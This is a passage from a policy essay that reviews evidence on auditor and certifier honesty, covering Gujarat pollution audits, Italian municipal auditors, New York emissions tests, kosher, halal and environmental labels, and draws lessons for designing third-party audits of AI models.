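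The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. If the same share of readings truly complied as under the old system, the chance that a passing reading was truly compliant rose from 66% to about 91%. Auditors still invented some readings. For particulate matter, 39% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

The same audit firms reported differently depending on who chose them, how they were paid and whether anyone was likely to check their work, so the result is not explained by better auditors moving to the new system. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms with themselves and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old.

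About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from Duflo and colleagues' research network, gives the reduction as 28%.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean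 up, but changed little for plants modestly over the limit.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting. A few plants with extreme readings account for much of the estimated reduction, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and among those that did file, the effect on pollution is too small to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided filing. They also caution that the trial lasted only two years and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

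### Separating the four changes

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so a comparison with the old system measures only the package's combined effect. The results would have looked the same if the back-checks alone had caused that effect, or if no single change would have worked without the others. The researchers observed three of the 16 possible combinations of the four changes: none of them, the first three together, and all four. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

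The changes probably depend on one another. Under the honesty condition in the previous section, random assignment and a fixed fee reduce what an auditor gains from a false pass, while back-checks raise the chance of detection. Without back-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks have less effect because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the sampling has good reason to keep inventing figures.

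In the trial, higher pay was probably not enough by itself to make auditors report honestly. The average fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, but an auditor who started to take proper samples spent about 26,000 rupees more, so honest auditing under the new system was usually no more profitable than inventing results had been under the old one. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were auditing, yet their reports differed between the two systems.

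The evidence for accuracy pay is better. In the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system gradually declined, as one would expect if plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy pay began. But the researchers did not randomise when accuracy pay began. They also reassigned auditors that year and showed each auditor how its earlier readings compared with the back-checks, and either change could have contributed to the jump.

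There is less evidence on back-checks alone. In the last season of the trial, the engineers made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, where auditors had not expected them. Audit firms with a recently checked client then reported more accurately at other plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors had realised these plants might be checked too, but call the evidence tentative.

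Gujarat reformed its audit system in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. If the state let the back-checks lapse, the trial would offer much less assurance that random assignment and fixed fees work, because the researchers never tested them without back-checks.

### Random assignment in Italian towns

Italy came closer to testing the effect of random assignment alone. Professional auditors must certify the budgets of Italian municipalities. The town council, in which the mayor has a majority, used to choose an auditor for three years and could then reappoint the same one. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a random draw from a list. The auditors' duties and the rules on their pay stayed the same. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between December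 2012 and 2015, and the timing had nothing to do with its finances. Towns that had not yet switched can therefore serve as a comparison group for those that had.

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) studies a reform that introduced randomly drawn auditors, using data from 5,603 municipalities. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both shares fell to about 1% or less. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their net budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this by raising more revenue, including over 20% more from property tax, without cutting spending. Vannutelli argues that stricter auditors gave mayors a reason to pursue tax evaders they had tolerated before.

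Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found nearly the opposite. Reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per resident, and towns failed more of the official tests of financial health. They also regard this as a success, because they think the old accounts were too flattering and the new ones more truthful. They tested this with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in naturally occurring figures. Invented figures tend not to follow it. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy fitted the law better, but accounts in the country as a whole did not.

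Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of comparison group. Barone and colleagues include regions with special autonomy, where the reform did not apply during the years they studied. Vannutelli excludes those regions because they set their own fiscal rules. When Barone and colleagues break down their estimate, they find a fall of €49 to €86 per resident in the comparison with towns that never switched, and anything from a fall of €12 to a rise of €13 in comparisons among towns that switched at different times. The latter comparisons are also flawed, because they sometimes use towns that had already switched as the benchmark. Vannutelli's method avoids this problem.

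The fall in surpluses is also fragile. It shrinks to between €9 and €15 when Barone and colleagues drop the most extreme values, and in towns with more than 15,000 people it becomes a rise of €23 to €36. The two papers define the surplus differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Vannutelli's result looks more reliable, especially because the effects were stronger in places with many undeclared buildings, where stricter enforcement could uncover the most unpaid tax.

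Neither study, however, has anything like Gujarat's back-checks. A reported surplus can change because the finances changed or because the accounts became more or less honest, so supporters of random assignment could have claimed either a larger or a smaller surplus as a success. Judging a reform of AI auditing by the number of models that pass would raise the same problem, because stricter auditors lower the pass rate and better models raise it.

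Besides changing who chose the auditor, the Italian reform practically ended reappointment, which 57% of auditors had previously obtained, and almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list. Vannutelli finds signs that several of these changes mattered. The effects were stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term, and so could still hope for a second, and where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. In small towns, most of the improvement came from auditors who were new to municipal work. But larger towns had to take experienced auditors and still improved, so newcomers cannot be the whole explanation.

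In a more recent summary of the study, Vannutelli reports that the effects were larger where auditors had been most at risk of capture, but also grew with the auditor's expertise. This suggests a trade-off, since a randomly drawn auditor owes the client nothing but may know less about the client's affairs than the one the client would have picked. The trade-off is likely to be sharper for AI models, because far fewer people are competent to examine them than to audit town budgets, for which Italy had over 150,000 registered accountants to draw on.

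Random assignment may also be hard to keep in place. In December 2019, large Italian municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit boards.

### Competition for customers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. A garage that passes a car that exceeds the limits may keep its owner as a repair customer, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Those with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, raised the pass rate, though by less than the one before. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

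The pattern of leniency fits this pressure. New facilities, which had few regular customers, became lenient more readily under competition than established ones did. Competition had less effect on facilities whose customers were less likely to leave.

The main doubt about these results is that competitors did not open at random. Garages are closer together in densely populated areas, where the cars may be different, so a high pass rate could mean cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues address this by comparing cars of different ages, which garages test differently. Cars built before 1996 undergo a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can rig by making temporary adjustments or testing another car instead. For newer cars, the garage reads the faults recorded by an on-board computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate. Cleaner cars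 alone would not explain that, so at least part of the effect is probably cheating.

Cheating in such markets can be widespread. Bennett and colleagues cite studies using data from California, Mexico and New York that estimated garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. In 2001, covert inspectors in Salt Lake City found nearly 10% of facilities openly testing one car in place of another.

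New York's experience also bears on proposals to fix certifiers' fees. Where the government limits what garages can charge, they cannot compete on price, and Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency becomes a way to compete. Gujarat's auditors received a flat fee but were also assigned at random, so they had no customers to win. A fixed fee for AI audits would not offer the same protection if developers could still choose the auditor. This supports Farhi and colleagues' argument, in the previous section, that the client's choice of certifier matters more than the source of the fee, at least for this kind of misconduct.

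A similar effect appears in credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, which gave companies that issue bonds a third major rating agency to choose from. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary, the added competition raised ratings and made them less accurate. Fitch did not expand at random either, so changes in the bond market could explain some of the rise. But the result agrees with the evidence from New York and with the models in which certifiers can get away with false passes.

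A market with few certifiers may still produce unreliable reports. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors in concentrated markets to care more about their reputations, but they add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

### Payment and repeated visits

International brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, covering nearly 6,000 suppliers according to their 2021 summary. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team was all male, had less experience or training, or included someone who had audited the factory before.

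The results on training and experience matter because a poorly trained auditor can grant a false pass by overlooking a violation, whereas the economic models in the previous section mostly treat a false pass as a deliberate choice. Changing how auditors are paid and assigned won't prevent these oversights, and a reform that increases independence by bringing in less experienced auditors could cause more of them.

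These correlations come from ordinary business, though, and each has other possible explanations. Buyers may pay for audits mainly at factories they already distrust, which would have more violations no matter who paid. A returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones found last time. Statistical controls can reduce such problems but, unlike random assignment, cannot rule them out.

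Studies of credit ratings can compare different ratings of the same company, so that differences between companies cannot easily explain a gap in the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite one such study by Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. The two agencies may have used different methods, but that alone would not make the gap grow with the amount of business at stake.

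Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at a single rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of debt at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the knowledge to give better ratings, which makes commercial pressure a more likely explanation for the weaker ratings than ignorance. However, the study did not test this explanation by changing anyone's pay or assignment.

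### Rotation and inspection of auditors

Requiring clients to change auditors regularly may reduce leniency that comes from familiarity, but auditors still have to persuade the next client to hire them, and a reputation for leniency helps. The factory audits support rotation, as do the stronger effects in Italian towns whose outgoing auditors could still hope for reappointment. But Gujarat's old system already required rotation after three consecutive years, and 29% of readings were still false reports of compliance.

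Rotation also depends on having other auditors to turn to. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation before Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. Vannutelli cites research which found that the time limits introduced after the Enron scandal had limited effect, because a few large firms dominate the market. If the same firms exchange clients every few years, each has reason not to antagonise a company it may want back.

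A drawback of changing auditors is that a new one has to learn the client's business and may miss things while doing so. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this takes a lot of work, as with a large company's accounts. For AI, the problem would be substantial if each new auditor had to learn how a developer trains, tests and modifies its models. An audit firm could keep some of that knowledge by changing the individuals on its team while keeping the client. The factory study suggests that this might help, since it measured whether individual auditors had visited before. But the firm would still have a financial interest in keeping the client.

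Sarbanes–Oxley introduced public oversight of auditors by setting up a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The law also restricted auditors' consulting work, so a simple comparison of audits before and after it would not isolate the effect of oversight.

The clearer lesson from Gujarat is that oversight works better when it repeats some of the auditors' measurements. Under the old system, the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but its reviews of their reports were mostly a formality. Reading each report more carefully would have achieved little, because an invented reading of 90% of the limit looks just like a real one. The back-checks produced new measurements to compare with the auditors' own. Similarly, an inspector could catch an AI auditor's invented test result by rerunning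 some of the tests, but would miss it by only checking that the files are complete.

Oversight may also determine whether better pay helps. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The honesty condition implies the same for certifiers.

### Which remedies have causal support

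The full Gujarat package has the strongest support. A randomised trial showed that it greatly reduced false reports, and the result is hard to attribute to better auditors because the same audit firms were compared under both systems. Random assignment combined with an end to reappointment has good but weaker support from Italy, where the two studies disagree about what happened to reported finances. The evidence for paying auditors for accuracy comes from a before-and-after comparison within the Gujarat trial, and the evidence for tests that leave the examiner less room for manipulation comes from comparing older and newer cars in New York.

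The case for the other remedies rests mostly on plausibility. Payment by someone other than the client fits the evidence from factories and credit ratings, but none of these studies changed only the payer. Better training also fits the evidence, but none of the studies isolated its effect. Compulsory rotation has mixed support at best, and Gujarat's experience is a good reason not to rely on it alone. Payment in advance, which New York's attorney general negotiated with the credit rating agencies in 2008, makes sense in theory, but none of these studies tested it.

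A regulator that wanted to copy the Gujarat package for AI would need enough competent auditors, tests that a second team could repeat, and the willingness to penalise developers for what honest reports revealed. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, standard procedures for measuring pollution, and a regulator that sometimes cut off a plant's electricity.

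## Kosher and halal certification

The Gujarat trial made auditors more honest partly by taking away the client's choice of auditor. American food companies choose and pay the agencies that certify their products as kosher, and can switch agencies. The models and experiments described so far suggest that such a market should produce many false passes, and a century ago it did. Today false passes appear to be rare, at least for packaged food, so kosher food is an important test of whether client-paid certification can work.

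Food is kosher if it meets Jewish dietary law, which rules out some animals, prescribes how to slaughter others and keeps meat apart from milk. Hot food also takes on the status of the equipment it touches, so carrots cooked in a pan that recently held pork are not kosher. *Kosher Without Law* (Sigman, 2004) points out that shoppers cannot see whether food is kosher, and that chemical tests seldom settle it.

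### From widespread fraud to trusted agencies

In 1925, New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was falsely labelled. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) reports that trade groups and consumer advocates thought the true share was between 50% and 65%. Most of the people who vouched for the meat worked for the companies that sold it, according to a Jerusalem Post review of Lytton's work.

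Jewish community councils in Europe had the legal power to decide who could slaughter and sell kosher meat, but they had no such power in America, where anyone who disliked a congregation's rules could join or found another. The government had too few inspectors to replace the councils. By the late 1930s, New York City and the state together had 16 full-time kosher inspectors for the city's 18,000 food businesses.

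Lytton traces the recovery to packaged food, which gave producers less to gain from cheating. Kosher meat needs a specially trained slaughterer and supervision from slaughter to sale, and a fraudulent butcher could avoid these costs while still charging the kosher price. A factory usually needs only an initial inspection and then visits that range from weekly to yearly. Suppose a full-time supervisor costs $45,000 a year, the middle of the range quoted in JTA's *Case of the Non-kosher Chicken Could Spark Changes in Industry* (2006). That is 45 cents a pound for a butcher who sells 100,000 pounds of meat a year, but less than half a cent a package for a factory that makes ten million packages a year, and most factories don't need anyone full-time.

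The Orthodox Union (OU), a nonprofit federation of synagogues, was the agency that gained most from this change. It competed with individual rabbis who certified food to supplement their salaries and took payment directly from the companies. Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took over the OU's certification service in 1950, had companies pay the head office instead, so inspectors earned a fixed salary whatever they decided. An inspector no longer lost income by refusing a client, although the OU still did. The number of companies the OU certified rose from 37 in 1945 to 475 in 1970.

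The Orthodox Union (OU) had originally planned to pay for supervision itself, to avoid any conflict of interest. Sigman suggests that by 2004 certification was probably funding most of the OU's other divisions.

### How supervision works

A company that wants a kosher seal tells the certifier every ingredient, supplier, cleaning agent and production step it uses, and everything else it makes at the same plant. The certifier traces each ingredient to its source, because a term like "artificial flavors" can hide an animal product. It then inspects the plant and may ask for changes. If it accepts the company, their contract forbids the company to change any ingredient, supplier or process without the certifier's written consent, and specifies how much supervision the plant needs.

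Inspectors also make surprise visits. One administrator told Sigman that inspectors should search the garbage at the beginning and end of a visit, to see what the plant normally throws away and what it wanted to hide. Restaurants and butchers are harder to supervise because they handle meat and change what they prepare from day to day, so some certifiers keep a supervisor there full-time.

When a certifier finds a violation, it can demand a correction, order a recall or drop the client. It can also withdraw its certificate retroactively, including for food that buyers may already have eaten. Sigman finds that certifiers rarely do this, because it undermines confidence in everything else they certify.

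### Lytton's five conditions

Lytton argues that five features of the market keep kosher certifiers reliable. One is *demand* from companies, which put up with inspections and pay for them because they expect the seal to increase sales. Rosenberg told food executives that kosher buyers were concentrated in big cities, where extra sales would win a product better shelf space and so attract other shoppers. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines credited the OU seal with raising cake-mix sales among ordinary consumers by 40% in two months.

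Such figures come mostly from people with an interest in promoting certification. The Forward's *In Kosher, We Trust?*, a review of Lytton's book *Kosher* (2013), complains that Lytton interviewed the heads of the agencies but cites no conversations with supervisors on the ground, certified companies or consumers. Demand for a seal also doesn't guarantee that it is informative. The OU has certified laundry detergent, which isn't food. Rosenberg defended this by saying that the easy money from soap paid for the costly supervision of chickens.

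Another condition is *competition on reliability*. Nobody can trademark the plain letter K, but the OU and its main rivals each have a distinctive symbol, so a buyer who finds a mistake knows which agency to blame. Lytton credits this competition with better training, bans on gifts from clients and regular public alerts about the agencies' own mistakes. Food companies want a seal that strict shoppers will accept, which a lenient certifier cannot provide, whereas New York's garages competed for drivers who only wanted to pass.

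Sigman gives a less flattering account of this competition. The leading agencies have tended towards ever stricter standards, but many others have very few, and one person in the industry estimated that about 70% of certifiers were outside the Orthodox mainstream. Agencies do not publish their detailed standards, so most observant shoppers remember which few symbols they can trust. Competition has therefore kept the well-known agencies strict without driving out the lax ones.

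The third condition, *mutual dependence*, is the most unusual. Suppose that agency A certifies a vanilla extract and agency B certifies an ice cream made with it. If the vanilla is not kosher, the ice cream carrying B's symbol is not kosher either, so B asks A about its standards and inspections before accepting the vanilla. If the answers are unsatisfactory, B rejects the vanilla, the vanilla company loses a customer, and A may lose the vanilla company as a client. The roles are reversed when A certifies a cookie made with a flavouring that B certifies. Each agency therefore has a reason to check the other's work and can harm the other's business by rejecting the ingredients it certifies.

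This happens routinely and costs the public nothing, but it is weaker than Gujarat's back-checks because B mainly reviews A's standards and routines and does not repeat A's inspection. The paperwork can also be false. One agency told Sigman that some Chinese plants had copied kosher certificates and presented them to the certifiers of products further down the supply chain. Agencies that depend on each other can also have a reason to keep quiet about a rival's failures, since, as Lytton observes, they avoid public quarrels that would tarnish the whole industry.

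Lytton's fourth condition is *concentration*. The United States has over 300 kosher certifiers, but five of them control more than 80% of the market. These five founded a trade association in 1985, through which they agree on common standards and share information about certifiers that fall short. The association cannot punish anyone, but a small agency whose seal the large ones reject will struggle to keep clients that sell ingredients. The large agencies can also use this power to exclude competitors. The head of OK, a rival of the OU, told Lytton that "a mafia" controlled kosher meat certification in America, a market in which the OU has a near-monopoly.

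The last condition is a core of *vigilant consumers*. By Lytton's figures, only about 8% of the Americans who deliberately buy kosher food are religious Jews, but these buyers read labels closely and call the agencies' hotlines. They notice, for example, when a product labelled milk-free lists a dairy ingredient. *Kashrus Magazine*, a consumer publication, used to offer $10 for a report of an unknown symbol or mislabelled product, and reported over 200 mislabelled products a year. These buyers make this effort because they believe that non-kosher food harms them spiritually, and everyone else who buys kosher food benefits from it.

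Customers can also act against a certifier's advice. In 1990, a supervisor reported finding non-kosher ducks at a kosher Chinese restaurant near Washington. The certifier eventually cleared the owner and fired the supervisor, but the owner said the rumours had cost over $30,000 and decided to sell. Customers who disregard a certifier make it harder for it to protect a guilty client, but they may also ruin an innocent one.

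Lytton adds a *shared mission* to the five conditions. The rabbis who work at these agencies consider it a grievous sin to cause another Jew to eat non-kosher food. This supports the honesty condition by giving them a reason not to issue a false pass even when it is unlikely to be detected.

### How reliable the seals are

The OU certifies about half a million products a year. Its legal department investigates around 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and takes action in about 50, or one for every 10,000 products. This ratio is a poor measure of the false-pass rate, because it includes only cases that came to the OU's attention, and some may involve companies that used the symbol without permission.

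State inspections provide better evidence. From 2005 to 2010, New York's inspectors made over 3,700 visits to nearly 900 industrial kosher plants and found four violations, about one for every 900 visits. Sigman reports 389 violations in all 31,292 of the state's kosher inspections from 1998 to 2001, a rate more than ten times as high. The periods differ, and strict buyers would have avoided some of the violators anyway, but the gap fits Lytton's argument that there is less to gain from cheating on packaged food.

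These inspections were imperfect back-checks. One certifier complained to Sigman about "surprise" visits that were scheduled for the following Tuesday. In 2011, budget cuts led New York to dismiss ten of its eleven kosher inspectors, which ended the best independent check on the industry.

The 40% figure from 1925 is for meat, while the figure of one violation in 900 visits is for factories, so comparing them doesn't show that better certifiers caused the whole improvement. Lytton gives no recent figure for meat, and the best-known frauds of the past 40 years all involved it. In 1986, a court fined a Brooklyn company more than $1 million for selling non-kosher tongue and brisket, JTA reports. In 2013, a Los Angeles shop passed off ordinary meat as premium kosher meat, according to JTA's *A history of kosher meat scandals* (2013).

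In 1987, an employee revealed that the Chicago producer of Shelat kosher chicken, which the OU certified, packed non-kosher food under the kosher label at night, after the supervisor had gone home. The OU confirmed this with a surprise inspection, and a court ordered a recall of about 350,000 pounds of meat and poultry. Sigman found no noticeable dip in the kosher market afterwards and no clear sign of lasting harm to the OU, which buyers could see as another victim of the fraud. The agencies tightened their monitoring of clients, but the case suggests that a dominant certifier may lose much less from wrongly certifying a product than it would in the reputation models.

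### The Monsey fraud

In September 2006, the Orthodox community of Monsey, New York, learned that a trusted butcher, Shevach Meats, had been repackaging cheap non-kosher chicken as kosher. Estimates of how long this went on range from eight years to more than ten. Local rabbis told families to purify any silverware that might have touched the meat in the past decade.

Several of Lytton's conditions seemed to hold in Monsey. Demand was strong, the customers were among the most observant in the country, and the butcher and his certifier, a respected local rabbi, belonged to the same religious community. Kosher Nexus reports that one customer had complained that the chickens were less salty than usual. This was a clue, since salting is part of making meat kosher. In a news story reprinted by Kosher Nexus (2006), a veteran kosher administrator said he had pointed out problems at the shop years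 earlier and nobody had acted.

A supplier exposed the fraud when it noticed that the butcher was still selling its brand months after its deliveries had stopped. When rabbis opened the boxes, they could tell from the skin, the missing salt and the kidneys still inside that the chickens were not kosher. A competent second examiner would have caught the fraud at any time in those years.

The shared religious mission, which might have kept a certifier honest, seems to have made things worse by persuading this one to skip the checks. OK Kosher's *Meat Scandal* recounts that the agency asked someone involved in certifying the shop whether it had a full-time supervisor. The person replied that the owner was an observant Jew, so there had been no reason to suspect him.

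OK also reviewed other agencies' proposed remedies. It saw little use in forgery-proof holograms, for example, because a dishonest owner who kept the holograms could stick them on any chicken. It recommended a full-time supervisor who holds the only keys to the shop and its refrigerators, and a system for tracking meat from the slaughterhouse to the shelf. OK sells supervision, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but it is probably right that a seal gives little assurance while the client controls both the goods and the labels. One local agency began a cheaper check, comparing how much meat its 12 butchers had bought with how much they had sold. A later section considers proposals to station auditors inside AI laboratories.

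### What a kosher seal covers

Many people buy kosher food because they think it is safer. Lytton's *Kosher Certification*, in Food Safety News, explains that this belief is only partly justified. Kosher inspectors check carefully for insects, which are not kosher, but have no particular expertise in bacterial contamination.

A more bitter dispute about scope followed an immigration raid in May 2008 at Agriprocessors in Postville, Iowa, then the largest kosher slaughterhouse in the United States. The raid drew attention to allegations of child labour and dangerous working conditions. The OU's seal covered how the plant slaughtered and prepared meat under kosher law, which in this narrow sense does not depend on how a company treats its workers. Critics thought a religious seal should also reflect the treatment of workers, and leaders of Conservative Judaism, a less strict movement than Orthodoxy,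 developed a separate ethical seal. After Iowa brought criminal charges over child labour, the OU threatened to withdraw its certification unless the company changed its management, even though the seal did not cover labour practices.

In Israel, the state-backed Chief Rabbinate controls kosher certification. *Shaking Up Israel's Kosher Certification System*, in the Jewish Review of Books, reports that restaurants and banquet halls in Jerusalem stopped hiring a belly dancer in 1988 because the city's religious council had threatened to revoke their kosher certificates. An American restaurant in the same position could have looked for another certifier. When the rabbinical organisation Tzohar began offering rival supervision in 2018, the law prohibited it from using the word "kosher", its founder writes in the Jewish Journal.

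The Kohelet Policy Forum (2024), an Israeli free-market think tank, wants to allow private certifiers under the Rabbinate's supervision, which would make the Rabbinate more like an accreditor. The Israeli cases show how a monopoly can abuse a seal that businesses need, but not whether Israeli or American seals have more false passes.

### Halal certification

Halal food, which meets Islamic dietary law, poses the same problem for buyers, but its certifiers disagree more openly about what the law requires. In Britain, the Halal Monitoring Committee rejects meat from animals stunned before slaughter, while the Halal Food Authority accepts some forms of stunning that do not kill the animal. Both kinds of meat are sold as halal, which dilutes the label even though no one is being dishonest. A buyer who cares about the difference has to know the certifiers' rules.

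Malaysia deals with rival standards through its Department of Islamic Development (JAKIM), which certifies food at home and lists the foreign certifiers whose halal seals it accepts on imports. A foreign certifier that wants clients who export to Malaysia therefore has to satisfy JAKIM, much as the vanilla certifier has to satisfy the ice cream certifier. But the officials may have less reason to be strict, because an official who accepts a bad certificate may lose nothing personally, whereas an agency that accepts bad vanilla damages its own business.

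In December 2020, Malaysian newspapers reported that a syndicate had for years imported meat from uncertified sources, repackaged it with fake halal labels and bribed officials to let it in. If the reports are right, the weak point was between the slaughterhouse and the shop, as in Monsey, and careful vetting of foreign certifiers could not have stopped the fraud because the meat never went through a recognised certifier.

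Australia leaves halal certification for its domestic market largely to private bodies. A Senate committee investigated food certification in 2015, after campaigners claimed that halal fees financed terrorism. It found no evidence of a direct link but heard complaints about inconsistent standards and unclear fees. It suggested that the halal industry consider a single certification authority with a single mark. A single authority would reduce confusion among buyers, but would also end competition on reliability and could create a monopoly like Israel's. Sigman advises consumer groups in newer markets, including halal food, to be wary of governments setting standards and to seek laws that support private certification instead.

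### Whether AI has the same conditions

Examining an AI model, like certifying packaged food, can cost very little per user because one examination can serve millions of people. But the gain from cheating is probably much larger for AI. A food factory can often become kosher by replacing an ingredient or cleaning its equipment. A developer whose model fails a safety examination may have to retrain it or delay its release while competitors go ahead. Avoiding that delay through a false pass is likely to be worth far more to the developer than the examination costs.

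Demand for AI certificates comes mostly from business customers and is weaker than the demand that keeps kosher certifiers strict. Observant Jews refuse food without an acceptable seal and have plenty of other food to choose from, but a company that wants one of the most capable AI models has only a few suppliers. Its purchasing department may also just need a certificate for its files, in which case a lax certifier will do as well as a strict one.

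*Competition on reliability* requires buyers to learn about certifiers' mistakes. Kosher agencies publish several alerts a month, and AI certifiers could do the same. But at present, a false pass on a model's safety would probably go unnoticed for a long time, so a strict certifier has little chance to prove it is better than a lax one.

*Concentration* among certifiers would be easy to achieve in AI, but the clients are concentrated too. The OU had 475 client companies in 1970. In the earlier model of a client that threatens to leave, a certifier with 475 equal clients does better to refuse a false pass if the chance of detection is above about 0.2%. For a certifier with five clients, the threshold is 20%. Both figures assume that exposure destroys the certifier's business. If exposure lost the certifier only a tenth of its business, which the Shelat case makes plausible, the OU's threshold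 would rise to about 2%, and the certifier with five clients would profit from the false pass even if detection were certain.

*Mutual dependence* looks more promising, because companies build AI products on other companies' models, as food companies use other companies' ingredients. Suppose one certifier examines a medical assistant built on a model that another certifier has approved. If the model has a hidden defect, the assistant may harm patients while carrying the first certifier's seal, so the first certifier has good reason to ask how the second tested the model.

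A certifier of AI products would have less power than an ice cream certifier, however. If an ice cream certifier rejects the vanilla's certificate, the company can buy vanilla elsewhere. A certifier of AI products that rejected a leading model's certificate would have to turn away every client that uses the model, and those clients could go to a more lenient certifier. Product certifiers also rely on model certifiers, who seldom have to rely on them in return. And kosher law is clear that a forbidden ingredient can spoil the whole product, while an AI certifier can exclude the underlying model from its scope.

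Application certifiers are therefore unlikely to check model certifiers closely unless someone requires it. An insurer or large customer could require a product's certificate to list the exact model version and the model certificate it relies on, and to lapse if the model changes, much as the kosher contract bans unapproved changes of ingredients. Several large application certifiers could also agree on what they will accept from model certifiers, so that none of them loses clients by being stricter than the others.

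The obvious candidates for a *vigilant minority* are independent researchers, who already look for dangerous or biased behaviour in released models. They can find defects that show up in use, but they can't see whether a developer ran the safety tests it described, just as kosher shoppers can't see how a factory prepared the food they buy. Researchers also buy too little to punish a certifier alone. Insurers and large business customers have more leverage and, if they bear the losses, a financial reason to investigate. The most useful arrangement would probably let researchers test models without fear of legal action and have insurers raise premiums when the researchers find that a certified model is unsafe.

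Employees and suppliers may matter even more, since they exposed the Shelat and Monsey frauds after inspectors and customers had missed them. This is an argument for letting an AI developer's staff report directly to the certifier.

AI safety probably comes closest to meeting the condition of a *shared mission*, because many people in the field believe that a dangerous model could do enormous harm. That belief may lead some certifiers to refuse to issue a false pass even when it would be profitable. But the field is small, and auditors and developers often know one another and share concerns. A certifier that skips a test because the developer's staff obviously care about safety would repeat the mistake made in Monsey.

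## Environmental labels

Kosher certifiers inherited their standard from Jewish dietary law, though they argue over details. Environmental labels have no inherited standard, so somebody must first decide how many fish a fleet may catch or how much old forest a logger must leave standing. Shoppers can't judge the rule or whether the producer followed it. These labels are therefore useful for studying standard owners as well as certifiers.

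### Who writes the rules and who pays

Environmental groups, timber traders and representatives of forest communities founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Its members vote on its rules in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes regardless of its size, so logging companies cannot take control by signing up more logging companies.

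The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which labels wild-caught seafood, has no voting members. A board of trustees now has the final say over its standard, after consulting outsiders. The conservation group WWF and Unilever, then one of the world's largest seafood processors, set up the MSC in 1997. Environmentalists, academics and the seafood industry worked for two years on its first criteria, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013).

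Neither the FSC nor the MSC examines producers itself. A forest owner or fishery chooses and pays a commercial certifier. Assurance Services International, which began as the FSC's own accreditation unit, accredits the certifiers for both schemes. Christian and colleagues cite the MSC's estimate that most fisheries pay between $15,000 and $120,000 for certification. Successful clients also pay for annual audits and a later reassessment, so a certifier that refuses certification loses several years of income.

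The MSC charges companies that use its logo a fee based on the volume of seafood they sell, though its defenders stress that it takes no money directly from fisheries or certifiers (HuffPost, *Protecting B.C. Salmon Stocks*). The logo fees grew from 7% of its budget in 2006 to 49%, or $10.2 million, in 2011. The MSC therefore earns more when more fish qualifies, much as the accreditors described earlier earn more when more certificates are in force.

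Large buyers add to the pressure. In 2006, Walmart pledged to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC-certified fisheries by 2011, and Christian and colleagues write that this pushed the MSC to certify big fisheries faster. Observant Jews can do without a product if they doubt it is kosher, but a retailer that has made a public pledge like Walmart's needs a lot of certified fish, and a stricter standard makes the pledge harder to keep.

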